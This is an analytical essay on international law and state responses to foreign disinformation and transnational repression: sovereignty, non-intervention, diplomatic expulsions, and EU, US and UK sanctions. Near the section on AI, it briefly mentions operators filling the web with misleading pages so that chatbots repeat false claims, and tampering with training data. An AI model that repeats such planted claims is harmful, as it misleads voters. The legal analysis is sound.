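A state can infringe another's sovereignty by intruding on its territory. According to the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, it would do so if its officials entered the other country and secretly ran a disinformation campaign there without that country's consent. A fake account run from Moscow involves no such entry. It reaches readers through servers in their own country, but so does every legitimate foreign website, which is why Smulders rejects the idea that sending the data there is itself a trespass. A remote operation might still infringe sovereignty if it causes physical harm. Lahmann's example is false information that leads people to swallow a supposed remedy that seriously injures or kills them.

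A state can also breach another's sovereignty without affecting its territory, by interfering with or taking over functions that only a government may perform. Lawyers usually count elections, law enforcement, taxation and crisis management among these functions. Interference can be a breach even if it is unintended and causes no physical damage. It is less clear how serious the interference must be, though France and the Netherlands seem to favour a fairly high threshold.

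In *Disinformation in cyberspace*, Pijpers (2025) argues that Doppelgänger breached the sovereignty of the countries it targeted because it interfered with their political independence. Pijpers thinks that whether it was also an unlawful intervention depends on how one interprets the law. The experts who wrote the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, however, thought that propaganda generally does not violate sovereignty. Schmitt, who led the project, cites the long record of states spreading true and false propaganda during foreign elections.

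That record is strong but not conclusive evidence against a broad rule, because states often hide these operations, and a government that denies an operation is not claiming a right to conduct it. Smulders proposes judging each campaign by the government function it affects, the people it targets, and its timing and scale, with closer scrutiny of campaigns aimed at decision-makers. These factors are sensible, but Smulders offers them as a way to develop the law, so a government relying on them today would be taking a risk.

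### The old ban on subversive propaganda

States tried to control foreign propaganda long before social media. Early treaties of friendship included promises not to stir up revolt in the other country. A 1936 convention on broadcasting, drafted for radio, required parties to prevent broadcasts that incited people abroad to disturb internal order, as well as false broadcasts likely to harm international understanding. The convention has few parties, and several Western states left it in the 1980s, so it is of limited use against deepfakes even though its terms seem to fit them.

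The General Assembly's 1970 Friendly Relations Declaration is more useful because the ICJ treats it as reflecting customary law. It forbids states to incite subversive or terrorist activities aimed at violently overthrowing another state's government. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* similarly classifies propaganda designed to cause civil unrest as a likely breach of non-intervention. The old ban therefore survives mainly as an application of the non-intervention rule. It covers a fake broadcast that urges soldiers to mutiny, but probably not one that makes a finance minister look corrupt.

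### The rights of people harassed abroad

Transnational repression harms particular people, so human rights law seems a natural fit. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects privacy, reputation, free expression and the right to vote. Some states have linked human rights to cyber operations or disinformation. According to Gooden, Austria lists privacy, expression and association, and the Netherlands adds health and education. Costa Rica points out that measures against disinformation can restrict the right to receive information.

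The difficulty is that a state may not owe these rights to people abroad. Under the Covenant, each party owes them to individuals "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction". The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, does not read those words as permitting states to abuse people elsewhere. In *López Burgos v. Uruguay* (1981), it found Uruguay responsible after its agents abducted a man in Argentina and took him to Uruguay. In *Carter v. Russia* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights similarly held Russia responsible under the European Convention for the poisoning of Alexander Litvinenko in London.

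Both cases involved physical power over the victim, which a caller who frightens a dissident from another continent does not have. The Committee applies the right to life more broadly, saying that a state must respect it even for people abroad if the state's activities affect their lives directly and foreseeably. A credible death threat might meet that test, but a threat of deportation probably would not.

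Another argument focuses on where officials act. In *Wieder and Guarnieri v. the United Kingdom* (2023), the European Court held that Britain had to respect the privacy of two people living abroad when its agencies intercepted and searched their communications in Britain. By analogy, a security officer who writes threats from his own country is acting on that country's territory, wherever the victim reads them. The argument is promising but goes beyond what the Court decided, and Russia left the European Convention system in 2022.

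Even if read generously, the Covenant would not bind every likely offender. Russia and Iran have ratified it, but China has only signed it, in 1998, so a claim against China would have to rest on customary law, where the scope of rights such as free expression is much less certain. The United States has also long denied that the Covenant applies outside a party's territory, so a US complaint under it about a foreign operation would be hard to reconcile with that position.

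### Diplomats and due diligence

A narrower rule can help where coercion is missing. Article 41 of the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations requires diplomats not to interfere in the internal affairs of their host country. Interference need not be coercive, so an ambassador who secretly pays a local influencer to attack a candidate would breach the Convention even if nobody saw the resulting content.

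Diplomats are also allowed to promote their own country's interests, which makes their public criticism harder to judge. Complaining about a proposed law is usually part of an embassy's job, but running a network of fake local citizens plainly falls outside it. The rule only covers people with diplomatic status in the country concerned, so it does not apply to a contractor in Moscow or a spokesman in Beijing. Consular staff have a similar duty under a separate treaty.

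Under the duty of due diligence, a state must not knowingly let its territory be used for acts contrary to other states' rights. The ICJ stated this rule in the *Corfu Channel* case (1949), which arose from mines that damaged British warships in Albanian waters. According to CCDCOE, the African Union expressly applies the duty to operations that violate the ban on intervention, whether another state or a private group runs them. In 2020, New Zealand doubted that a duty specific to cyber operations had become law.

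An injured state that relies on due diligence need not prove who controlled the operators. If Germany could not show that the Social Design Agency followed the Kremlin's instructions in a particular campaign, it could still try to show that Russia knew about the campaign and could reasonably have stopped it. But due diligence does not make lawful propaganda unlawful, so Germany would also have to show that the campaign was contrary to its rights. That would raise most of the arguments about coercion and sovereignty again. France would face the same problem if it complained to Israel about the commercial network that attacked candidates in French municipal elections.

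### Three cases

The following cases assume that the operation is legally attributable to a foreign state, except where due diligence makes that unnecessary.

- **Fabricated videos.** Six weeks before a presidential election, an intelligence service releases dozens of AI-generated videos in which a candidate appears to admit taking bribes.
- **False voting dates.** Two days before the vote, residents of one district receive messages, apparently from the election commission, saying that voting there has moved to the following week.
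- **Fake immigration officer.** A caller claiming to be an immigration officer tells a dissident that her public statements have broken the law and that she may have to leave the country.

| Rule | Fabricated videos | False voting dates | Fake immigration officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-intervention | Probably no breach, unless the campaign is exceptionally large or incites violence | Likely breach if it could stop a significant number of people from voting | Probably no breach, unless the threat is a way of pressuring the host state |
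| Sovereignty | Disputed | Likely breach, except on Britain's view | Good argument for a breach, stronger if agents act inside the country |
| Subversive propaganda | No breach unless the videos incite revolt | No breach | No breach |
| Human rights | Reputation at stake, but reach doubtful | Right to vote at stake, but reach doubtful | Expression and privacy at stake, but reach doubtful |
| Diplomats' duty | Breach if accredited diplomats take part | Breach if accredited diplomats take part | Breach if accredited diplomats take part |
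| Due diligence | Depends on whether the videos violate the target's rights | Possible breach if a state knew and failed to act | Possible breach if a state knew and failed to act |

The fabricated videos are the least certain case under the non-intervention rule. The rule protects a country's free choice of president, but the foreign state has neither made a demand nor stopped anyone from voting. Germany would require violence before finding a breach. Austria might find one, because its own example of a breach involves false corruption claims, although in that example the government falls. Costa Rica's broad language would cover the videos more easily.

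Whether the videos violate sovereignty depends largely on what counts as the government's function. If the protected function is running the election, the videos leave it mostly intact, because officials can still register voters, open polling stations and count ballots. If it includes keeping public debate free from foreign deception, the videos interfere with it, but so would many things that states have done to each other for decades. For an ordinary campaign, the case against finding a violation looks stronger, and clearly so when viewers can recognise the videos as fake.

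The result could change if the candidate appeared to call on supporters to attack polling stations and the operators wanted a riot. That case would be close to Germany's example and to the old ban on inciting revolt. The riot video would be easier to call unlawful than the bribery video, even if the bribery video were better made and reached more people.

The false voting dates are much easier to classify. A voter who believes the message stays home without changing her mind, and the election commission loses control of when people in that district vote. New Zealand's position covers cyber operations that deprive a significant part of the electorate of the ability to vote, which fits this case well if enough people receive the message.

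Reaching a single district may not be enough, however. Messages to 30,000 people could be trivial in a national vote with 40 million voters, but decisive if that vote is close. If the district elects its own member of parliament, those 30,000 people may be most of the electorate for that seat. The likely effect on a particular contest therefore seems a better measure than the share of the national population reached. Most scholars would accept that an attempt can breach the rule, so a message could do so even if the commission corrected it within an hour, although one that only forty people received might never have been capable of a breach.

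The target has a simpler claim under sovereignty, because setting and announcing polling day are official functions, and the operators have both interfered with them and pretended to perform them. Britain could not make this argument, given its own position on sovereignty, and would have to rely on non-intervention. It would probably have a good case under the control reading.

The fake immigration officer's threat is the most obviously coercive of these cases in the everyday sense, but it pressures a dissident, and the non-intervention rule protects states. Unless the foreign government is using her to extract something from the host country, the threat probably does not breach the rule. One could argue that a systematic campaign takes away the host's control over free speech on its own territory, but few governments have said anything to support this.

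The host state's best claim is probably sovereignty. In the *Lotus* case (1927), the Permanent Court of International Justice said that a state may not "exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State" unless a rule permits it. Immigration enforcement belongs to the host government, and the caller has falsely claimed that authority to impose a foreign government's limits on speech. Because the caller cannot actually deport anyone, a sceptic could fairly object that one call is fraud rather than a takeover of immigration enforcement. But the call still interferes with enforcement, because real officers depend on people being able to tell who they are.

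If an agent came to the dissident's door, the host state would have a stronger claim based on territory, and Britain's doubts about cyber operations would not affect it. In the case OpenAI reported, Chinese operators allegedly posed as US immigration officials, but it is unclear from the published account whether they contacted the dissident in person. The forged US county court documents raise a similar issue because they imitate a court's authority. The United States could reasonably argue that both episodes violated its sovereignty, but its cautious view of remote operations would make that argument harder to press.

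### Whether AI alters the result

These rules apply whatever tool is used, so the use of AI doesn't by itself make an operation unlawful. A forged letter sent in 1950 announcing the wrong polling day would raise the same issues as a cloned voice announcing it today. However, using AI can change facts that affect how the rules apply.

Scale is the most important of these. An operator who once had to choose one district could send convincing false voting dates to every district, in several languages and in the voices of local officials. That could turn a minor interference into one that threatens the whole election. But even a large number of videos is unlikely to deprive a state of control over anything if nobody watches them.

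Secrecy also matters, mostly as evidence. Fake personas with realistic faces and biographies make it harder for readers to tell who is speaking, which supports the argument that the operation undermines their choice. They also make it harder for the target state to prove its claim. An operation is not lawful just because the victim is unaware of it, since on the control reading an undetected change to a vote count is as unlawful as a detected one.

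AI could make intent easier or harder to prove. Smulders presumes that deepfakes used to distort reality are malicious. This seems reasonable for a video that shows a candidate confessing to a crime she did not commit, although satire would need an exception. A record of prompts asking for messages that keep people from voting would be better evidence of intent than the messages themselves.

Automation can also weaken the inference of intent. Suppose a government's chatbot for citizens living abroad invents a polling date for their host country's election. Voters there might miss the election, though nobody intended that. This would probably not be intervention if the rule requires intent. It could still infringe sovereignty if enough voters were misled, because infringing sovereignty does not require intent. If officials learned of the error and left the bot running, intent would be much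 easier to infer.

AI may also create another way to breach international law. Operators can try to make other people's chatbots repeat false claims by filling the open web with misleading pages. Targeting chatbots probably doesn't change whether publishing those pages is lawful. But breaking into a server in another country to alter a model's training data may be a breach, because some lawyers think that altering data on foreign infrastructure violates territorial sovereignty even if nothing physically fails. On that view, the intrusion would be unlawful whatever the model later told its users.

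## Protests, expulsions and consulate closures

It is often unclear whether an influence operation broke international law. States can still respond with protests, expulsions and consulate closures, because these are acts of retorsion, which are lawful either way. In the Lieber Institute's *Responding to Malicious or Hostile Actions under International Law* (2022), Michael Schmitt explains that a government need not even keep such a response proportionate or expect it to work.

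### From private protest to closed consulates

The quietest option is a private protest, in which a diplomat delivers a note or a spoken complaint and neither government tells the press. The accused government can then stop without appearing to give in, and the accuser keeps its sources secret. Outsiders can't count these protests, so the public record probably makes governments look slower to complain than they are. Protesting in writing also has a modest legal use. Under the Articles on State Responsibility, a state can lose a claim by acquiescing in its lapse, and a written complaint makes it harder to argue that the state acquiesced.

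When a foreign ministry summons an ambassador, it usually announces it, and it may also publicly name the state it holds responsible. These statements are often meant for the country's own voters. CeMAS, a German non-profit research centre, had documented Storm-1516 before Germany's 2025 election, long before the government attributed it to Russia. In an interview for *Russian manipulation* (Göbel, 2025), CeMAS researcher Julia Smirnova still considered the official finding a major step, because explaining what happened helps to protect the public.

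Governments can also accuse a state together. In June 2024 the United States, Canada and Britain issued a joint statement accusing Russia of plotting to interfere in Moldova's presidential election. A joint statement makes it harder for the accused state to single out one critic for retaliation. Some signatories may rely on an ally's word instead of examining the evidence themselves.

Stronger responses reduce the other state's presence. A host state can expel particular diplomats, cap the size of an embassy or close a consulate. Closing a consulate ends its visa work and contact with local people, as well as any covert activity there.

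### What diplomatic law allows

Article 41 of the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations bans diplomats from interfering in the host state's internal affairs. The host normally cannot prosecute a diplomat it suspects of breaking this ban, because diplomats are immune from its criminal courts unless their own government waives that immunity.

Under Article 9 of the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, the host state may declare a diplomat persona non grata at any time, even before the person arrives, and need not explain its decision. The sending state must then recall the diplomat or end their work at the mission. If it refuses or takes too long, the host may stop recognising the person as a member of the mission.

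Under Article 11, unless the two states have agreed on the size of a mission, the host may require it to stay within limits that the host considers "reasonable and normal", given local conditions and the mission's needs. The sending state can argue that a limit does not meet this standard, but Article 9 sets no such standard for expulsions. A host that wants a smaller embassy can therefore avoid the argument by expelling staff and refusing to accept their replacements.

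A separate treaty, the Vienna Convention on Consular Relations, covers the officials who issue visas and help citizens abroad. Its expulsion rules are nearly the same as those for diplomats, but consular officers have narrower immunity from prosecution. A state can open a consulate only with the host's consent, and governments treat that consent as something they can withdraw.

The International Court of Justice's *Diplomatic and Consular Staff (Judgment)* (1980), usually called the Tehran Hostages case, explains why expulsion is so easy. Iran's foreign minister had tried to put the detention of US embassy staff in the context of more than 25 years of American interference, including alleged CIA complicity in the 1953 coup. The Court held that even proof of this would not have justified Iran's conduct, because diplomatic law already provides the defence against diplomats who abuse their position.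 Iran could have expelled the staff it suspected or, if the abuse was serious enough, broken off relations and closed the embassy, but it had done neither.

The Court also explained why a host need not give reasons. It can be difficult to prove that a diplomat was spying or interfering, or even to say where lawful information-gathering, which is part of a diplomat's job, becomes espionage. Article 9 lets the host act without resolving either problem. This is useful against influence operations because a press attaché who has lunch with a local editor may be doing ordinary embassy work or planting a false story, and the host can expel the attaché without proving which.

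The Court called diplomatic law a "self-contained régime" and its remedies "entirely efficacious", since a diplomat who is about to lose immunity will leave in their own interest. By this reasoning, a government cannot respond to a disinformation campaign by arresting the ambassador of the country that ran it or searching its embassy. But the Court was discussing abuses by members of a mission, so its reasoning does not limit a government to expulsion when a contractor in Moscow runs the campaign. The Court was also judging how well the remedy gets a person out of the country, which may do little to stop what that person's government is doing.

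### The United States and Russia, 2016 and 2017

On 29 December 2016 the Obama administration declared persona non grata 35 Russian officials it described as intelligence operatives, and gave them 72 hours to leave. It also closed two Russian-owned estates in Maryland and New York. The expulsion was probably the largest prompted by an influence operation. The administration was responding to Russia's interference in that year's presidential election, above all the hacking and leaking of Democratic Party emails, but also to the harassment of American diplomats in Russia.

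The administration did not publicly claim that the 35 had run the operation. In 2018 US prosecutors charged GRU officers based in and around Moscow with the hacking, and charged people linked to a St Petersburg office with running the fake American social media accounts.

On 30 December Russia's foreign minister proposed expelling 35 Americans in return. Vladimir Putin declined within hours and invited the children of US diplomats to holiday parties at the Kremlin, apparently hoping for better relations under Donald Trump. In July 2017, after Congress passed a new sanctions bill, Russia ordered the United States to cut its staff in Russia to 455 by 1 September, a number it said would match its own staff in the United States. Putin said the cut would affect 755 people. Many were Russians employed locally by the US missions, so this was not a mass expulsion of diplomats. The United States then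 temporarily stopped handling non-immigrant visas in Russia outside Moscow, and ordered Russia to close its San Francisco consulate and two annexes.

Russia waited seven months after the expulsions, then cut more than twenty times as many jobs as the number of diplomats expelled. The sanctions bill was the immediate trigger, though Russia also complained about the expulsions and the two estates. A government that expels diplomats therefore cannot assume that retaliation will come quickly or be the same size.

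### Canada and China, 2023

On 1 May 2023 *The Globe and Mail* reported on a 2021 Canadian intelligence assessment that China had sought information about an MP's relatives to put pressure on him. The MP was Michael Chong, a Conservative who had sponsored a motion calling China's treatment of the Uyghurs genocide. The newspaper linked Zhao Wei, an official at China's Toronto consulate, to the effort. On 8 May the foreign minister, Mélanie Joly, declared Zhao persona non grata. China responded the next day by ordering Jennifer Lynn Lalonde, a consul at Canada's Shanghai consulate, to leave.

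Canada expelled Zhao a week after the public learned of the assessment, which was almost two years old. Press coverage seems to have affected the timing more than new evidence did. David Johnston, whom the government had appointed to examine foreign interference, reported later that month that Chinese officials had looked for information about Chong, but he found no intelligence that they had gone on to threaten Chong's family. Canada could expel Zhao without establishing what he had done, on much less evidence than a prosecutor would have needed.

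If the allegation against Zhao was right, expulsion was an unusually fitting response, because a consular officer can gather information about a local politician. In August 2023 Canada's foreign ministry disclosed that a coordinated network on the Chinese messaging service WeChat had also spread false or misleading stories about Chong between 4 and 13 May, before and after Zhao's expulsion. The ministry thought it highly probable that China was involved but could not prove it. It complained to the Chinese ambassador about the campaign but did not expel anyone.

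### Germany and Russia, December 2025

On 12 December 2025, almost ten months after the federal election, Germany summoned the Russian ambassador, Sergei Nechayev, over the cyberattack on its air traffic control and over Storm-1516.

One false story accused Robert Habeck, the Greens' candidate for chancellor, of involvement in a corruption scandal worth millions of euros, and manipulated videos showed supposed Leipzig ballot papers that omitted the far-right Alternative for Germany (Issel and Blackburn, *Germany summons Russian ambassador over alleged election interference and cyberattacks*). Other stories claimed that Friedrich Merz, now chancellor, had shot baby polar bears in Canada. The ministry's spokesman listed artificially generated investigative reports, deepfake images, sham news sites and fabricated witness statements (AP, *Germany summons Russian ambassador over alleged sabotage,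 cyberattacks and election interference*, 2025).

Insurance Journal's *Germany Summons Russian Envoy Over Surge in Cyberattacks* (2025) describes a separate briefing in which officials said they had investigated ten cases between July 2024 and July 2025. They had attributed two social media campaigns to Russia by following payments and communications, and in some cases had found direct links to the GRU. Many of the posts were still online because most were not criminal. Germany could therefore respond with a summons in many cases where it could not prosecute. The Russian embassy called the accusations "baseless, unfounded and absurd", according to *Germany summons Russian ambassador over 'hybrid' attacks* (Connor, 2025).

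Germany promised "a series of countermeasures", but the measures it described were not countermeasures in the legal sense, since each was lawful anyway. It backed EU sanctions, and three days later the EU added 12 people and two entities to its sanctions list (Malta's Sanctions Monitoring Board, *Council Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2568*, 2025). One was John Mark Dougan, a former Florida deputy sheriff living in Moscow, whom the Council of the EU listed partly for his alleged support for Storm-1516. EU listings take longer than three days to prepare, so Germany probably timed the summons to come just before them.

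Germany also announced that EU states would monitor Russian diplomats' travel within the Schengen area, Europe's passport-free zone, from January 2026, and that Germany planned further limits on Russia's diplomatic staff, according to The Geopost's *Germany accuses Russia of cyberattacks and disinformation campaigns, summons russian ambassador* (2025). The EU had already adopted the travel rule in October 2025, so it was hardly a response to the new findings. Germany did not announce any expulsions over Storm-1516.

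Germany did expel a Russian embassy employee six weeks later, but over a suspected spying case, according to DW's *Germany investigates Russian espionage case* (2026). It went further after a failed attack in Leipzig in August 2026, which the government blamed on Russia. Its response included closing Russia's consulate general in Bonn from 18 September and ending the lease of the Russian House, a cultural centre in Berlin, according to the German Federal Foreign Office's *Statement by Foreign Minister Wadephul at a joint press conference* (2026). Foreign minister Johann Wadephul mentioned disinformation as part of Russia's wider conduct but presented these measures as a response to Leipzig.

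Germany could lawfully have closed the Bonn consulate in December 2025 but made a political choice not to. The law requires no particular level of harm for a closure. Governments are evidently more willing to accept retaliation after an attempted physical attack than after a fake video.

### Expulsions in 2026

No government appears to have expelled a diplomat in 2026 over an influence operation alone. Most expulsions with a stated reason concerned spying or physical threats. Cyprus expelled two Russians on suspicion of espionage, according to The Insider's *Cyprus expels two Russian diplomats suspected of espionage* (2026). Romania closed Russia's consulate in Constanta after a Russian drone hit an apartment building in May, and expelled an embassy employee in July after shooting down three more drones, according to Xinhua's *Romania expels Russian diplomatic after drone incursions* (2026).

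Hungary's case is harder to classify. In September its new government ordered ten members of Russia's mission to leave for activities "unacceptable for diplomats under the Vienna Convention", a description that would fit either spying or covert influence work. The foreign minister, Anita Orbán, did not specify the activities, according to Naharnet's *Hungary orders 10 Russian diplomats to leave over activities deemed unacceptable* (2026).

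The closest example of an expulsion over an influence campaign is probably in Kosovo, which on 2 December gave a Russian diplomat and two members of the UN mission 48 hours to leave. Foreign minister Glauk Konjufca said they were suspected of acting against the constitutional order and called the expulsions preventive, according to Lenta.ru's *Российскому дипломату в Европе дали 48 часов на выезд и запретили возвращаться* (2026). Such acts could include an influence campaign, but Konjufca did not allege one. Russia does not recognise Kosovo, and the Russian embassy in Serbia had dismissed earlier decisions of this kind as having no legal force.

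This record is hard to interpret because governments can expel people without giving reasons. A government might expel someone over an influence operation and give no reason, or cite espionage because the public takes it more seriously. There are few cases for measuring whether expulsions discourage influence operations, and the governments' motives in those cases are often mixed or hidden.

### What expulsion cannot reach

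The biggest limit is that most of the operators are not in embassies. The Social Design Agency works in Moscow, and the EU says Dougan does too. Germany could expel every Russian diplomat in Berlin without removing anyone who writes for the agency's or Dougan's websites.

EU states have expelled hundreds of Russian diplomats since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, according to The Insider's *Hungary expels Russian diplomats for the first time since 2018* (2026). In 2025 the EEAS still attributed more incidents to Russia than to any other state. This is weak evidence about whether expulsions deter influence operations, because such operations were not the main reason for the expulsions and nobody knows how many incidents there would have been without them. But it shows that a state can run a busy influence programme despite a large reduction in its embassy staff.

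The other limit is retaliation, and Russia often replies one for one. In July 2026 it expelled two Italian diplomats after Italy told two Russian military attachés to leave, as Xinhua's *Russia declares 2 Italian diplomats persona non grata* (2026) reports. A month after Romania's July expulsion, it expelled a Romanian diplomat in response, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Expels Romanian Diplomat in Tit-for-Tat Move* (2026), and it had already closed Romania's consulate in St Petersburg after losing its own in Constanta.

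A state that expels diplomats can lose more than its target, even if the target expels only the same number in return. A Western embassy in Moscow or Beijing gives its government information that it can't easily get from an official press, and helps citizens whom the local police detain. Russia can post on X in Italian without an embassy in Rome. Language models probably increase this imbalance, because an operator in Moscow can get fluent Italian from a chatbot without help from anyone posted to Italy.

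Expulsion is more useful when an operation depends on people inside the country. Embassy staff can pay a local influencer, cultivate a friendly politician, or find out where a dissident's children go to school. Consulates matter especially for transnational repression because they deal with emigrants who need passports and other documents. In July 2020 the United States closed China's Houston consulate, accusing its staff of economic espionage and of helping to pressure Chinese citizens to return home. China closed the US consulate in Chengdu within days. Expelling officials or closing a consulate can protect people whose names and addresses those officials know, although the officials' colleagues can still call them from the home country.

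## Sanctions and broadcast bans

A government can expel a consul but not a caricaturist in Moscow who has never left Russia. It can put her on a sanctions list, but an employee with no savings or plans abroad loses little from that. A sanctioned commentator who lives in Berlin or Brussels can lose access to a bank account overnight, and such cases raise most of the hard legal questions.

### How a listing works

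A listing needs a legal basis, and the EU created one for Russian influence operations on 8 October 2024. The Council of the EU, where member states' governments vote, adopted a decision and a matching regulation that set up a sanctions regime against Russia's "hybrid" activities, meaning hostile acts short of open war, from sabotage to disinformation. The regulation binds banks and companies directly.

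*Council Decision (CFSP) 2024/2643* (2024) allows the Council of the EU to list for sanctions anyone who carries out, supports, benefits from or facilitates Russian government policies that threaten democracy or security through any of eight kinds of activity. One is information manipulation and interference. Another is intimidating critics of Russia, with or without physical violence, so the regime also covers transnational repression. The Council may also list associates and supporters of those involved.

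Only the policies must be "attributable to the Government of the Russian Federation", a phrase that resembles the test for state responsibility. Few people would dispute that the war against Ukraine is Russian policy, so a writer who promotes it can meet the criterion even though international law would not treat her articles as Russia's own acts.

A member state or the EU's High Representative for foreign affairs proposes a name and must then support it with evidence, much of which is public. For example, in October 2023 the Moldovan businessman Anatolii Prizenko sent several Moldovans to France, where they painted Stars of David on the streets for money. He publicly accepted responsibility. The Council's published reasons cite media reports for the claim that the operation served the GRU. The Council can show open sources to a judge without exposing an agent, but they rarely identify who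 paid for an operation or ordered it.

The Council must decide unanimously, so any of the 27 governments can block a name or bargain over it. It publishes its reasons with the listing but doesn't warn the person beforehand. In January 2025 the EU's General Court approved this practice in a case brought by the Russian telecoms company MegaFon. According to EUobserver's *EU can sanction Russians without warning, court says*, the judges accepted that a warning would let targets move their money out of the EU.

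The effects begin at once. Banks must freeze the person's funds, and nobody under EU jurisdiction may provide them with money or other economic resources, even indirectly. Member states must refuse them entry and transit, although they may admit their own citizens. National authorities can release money for food, rent, medicine, taxes and lawyers. The EU's courts treat a freeze as a restriction on property that the Council has to justify. Kaja Kallas (2026), the High Representative, told members of the European Parliament that a freeze does not affect property rights because the EU does not confiscate anything. This is hard to accept, because someone who cannot sell a flat or pay an electricity bill without permission has lost most of what makes ownership useful.

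A listed person can send observations to the Council, which must then review its decision, or sue in the General Court and then appeal to the Court of Justice. Procedural mistakes by the Council don't always get a listing annulled. eucrim's *CJEU Rulings on Restrictive EU Measures against Russia* summarises a 2025 case in which the Council handed over the evidence file too late, but the General Court upheld a businessman's listing because he had not shown that earlier disclosure would have changed the outcome.

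A challenge to a sanctions listing is more promising when the Council's reasons are out of date. The General Court annulled two decisions against the Russian businessman Dmitry Pumpyanskiy because the Council had relied on executive positions he no longer held (Euronews, 2025). The case concerned the EU's sanctions over the war in Ukraine, but the same reasoning could help a propagandist who has changed jobs. The Council could still cite campaigns the person had previously worked on.

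A person can win in court and still remain under sanctions. In November 2026 the Court of Justice confirmed the annulment of the sanctions that the Council had imposed in May 2023 on Vladimir Plahotniuc, a Moldovan oligarch, but he stayed on an updated list, according to The Insider's *EU loses court battle over sanctions against convicted Moldovan oligarch Vladimir Plahotniuc* (2026). The Council can keep a person listed for new reasons even if a court rejects the old ones, and court cases take long enough that it can adopt the new reasons before the judgment.

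Listings can also end if the Council removes a name or lets the whole regime lapse. As of March 2026, the hybrid regime was due to expire on 9 October, but the Council was still adding names in November, so it had evidently extended the regime.

### The United States

The main American instrument against election interference is Executive Order 13848, which President Trump signed on 12 September 2018. It declares a national emergency over foreign interference in US elections and lets the Treasury freeze the property of anyone who takes part in, sponsors or conceals such interference. Congress delegated this power to the president in the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. The emergency lapses each year unless the president renews it. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) extends it for a year beyond 12 September 2026, so the order remains in force. The notice lists covert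 propaganda and disinformation as part of the threat.

On 31 December 2024 the US Treasury used the order to sanction the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow organisation founded by the nationalist thinker Aleksandr Dugin, and its director, Valery Korovin. According to the Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Entities in Iran and Russia That Attempted to Interfere*, a GRU officer directed Korovin and his staff in operations aimed at the 2024 presidential election. They used generative AI to write false stories quickly and spread them across at least 100 websites made to look like news outlets, so that the stories seemed to confirm one another. They also manipulated a video to support baseless accusations against a vice-presidential candidate.

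The center built its own server to run the AI tools and store their output. The Treasury says it did so because foreign web hosts would have blocked the work, and alleges that the GRU helped pay for the server, the websites and the rent on the apartment where the server was kept. This is unusually specific for a public accusation. If it is accurate, it is also better evidence of state direction than most governments publish, because it names a military intelligence unit as both a funder and the source of instructions.

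The listing had little effect on the server. American companies may no longer rent computing power to the center or sell it access to their models, but its operators had already arranged to do without such services. The sanctions probably cause more trouble for the unnamed helpers in the United States whom the Treasury mentions, since anyone there who knowingly takes the center's money now risks prosecution. Foreign banks also have a reason to refuse the center's business, because the Treasury can penalise them for certain dealings with a listed person.

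The same announcement covered the Cognitive Design Production Center in Tehran, which the Treasury describes as a subsidiary of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. The Treasury says the center had planned operations since at least 2023 to stir up tension among American voters. However, its legal ground for listing the center was that it belonged to or acted for the Guards, whose property the Treasury had already frozen. The Treasury therefore had to prove that relationship but did not have to prove that any of the plans went ahead. The Federal Register notice marks the center as subject to secondary sanctions, so a company in a third country that deals with it also risks American penalties.

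Executive Order 13848 covers only American elections. If Russia targets a German election or China harasses a dissident in California, the Treasury must use one of its several other authorities. It listed the Russian center under Executive Order 13848 and three other authorities, including a 2021 order on Russia's harmful activities abroad.

A listed person can ask the Treasury for removal or sue in federal court. American judges defer heavily to the government on national security and may read classified evidence that the claimant never sees, so the claimant may have to answer an accusation without knowing its source. The Treasury says sanctions are meant to change behaviour, not to punish, and presents removal as part of that purpose.

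### The EU's power over servers

The Council first used the hybrid regime on 16 December 2024, when it listed 16 people and three entities, according to IEU Monitoring (2024), which republished the announcement. The people listed included Artem Kureev, an officer of Russia's FSB security service who paid for the publication of pro-Russian articles; Nikolai Tupikin, whose company Structura worked on Doppelgänger; and Sofia Zakharova of Russia's Presidential Administration. The Council added the Social Design Agency to the same list almost two years later.

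According to The Brussels Times, the Council accused the 24 agency employees who joined them in November 2026 of helping to run what it called the "European counter-campaign" and the "Ukrainian counter-campaign". The agency itself was already under EU sanctions over Ukraine, and Martin notes that the two regimes have similar practical effects, so the new listing matters mostly for what the Council could do next.

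Since May 2025 the Council has been able to ban all transactions involving specific physical assets, including the hardware of digital networks. An asset qualifies if someone uses it for information manipulation that benefits the Russian government or is attributable to it. It also qualifies if a listed person owns or operates it, or others use it on that person's behalf. The ban applies only once the Council has added the asset to a separate list of assets.

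The agency might rent a server in Amsterdam through a front company. An ordinary asset freeze bars the Dutch owner from serving the agency, but the owner may have no idea who the customer is. If the Council lists the server itself, nobody in the EU may lease, sell or maintain it, whoever the customer claims to be. The owner then loses the income from the server and has a strong reason to check future customers.

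Operators can copy a website to another server within hours, while the Council needs a proposal and the agreement of 27 governments to list one. Many customers also rent a share of a large provider's computing power, so the Council has no single machine to name. Listing a server in Moscow, like the one the Treasury described, would have little effect, because EU companies may not supply its owner once the Council has listed that owner.

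The Council can also ban all dealings with companies that give technical or operational help to people engaged in hybrid activities, which looks more useful. If it named a hosting company that knowingly rents servers to Russian operators, that company would lose its EU customers and suppliers, and the operators would have to find another host willing to take the same risk. The EU took a comparable step in July 2026 under its separate sanctions against cyberattacks, when it listed Media Land, a "bulletproof" host (one that ignores complaints about its customers), according to Willkie's *UK and EU impose joint sanctions targeting Russian cyber networks* (2026).

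### Britain's listings

British ministers list people for sanctions under the Sanctions and Anti-Money Laundering Act 2018 and its regulations, chiefly the Russia regulations of 2019 in this context. A minister needs only reasonable grounds to suspect that someone meets the criteria. The UK government's *UK action against Russian foreign information warfare* (2025) links its listings to operations that support Russia's objectives and destabilise Ukraine. A campaign against a British election could qualify if it also served Russia's war, as many Russian campaigns do.

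In December 2025 the government listed Rybar, a widely read pro-war channel on Telegram; Pravfond, a Russian state foundation that supports compatriots abroad; and the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, which the United States had listed almost a year earlier. It announced further action in May 2026. On 13 July it listed 24 more people and entities, including GRU commanders, malware developers, and people associated with Rybar, whom it accused of interfering in elections in Moldova and Armenia. The EU announced its own cyber sanctions alongside these listings, the first time the two had acted together in this way.

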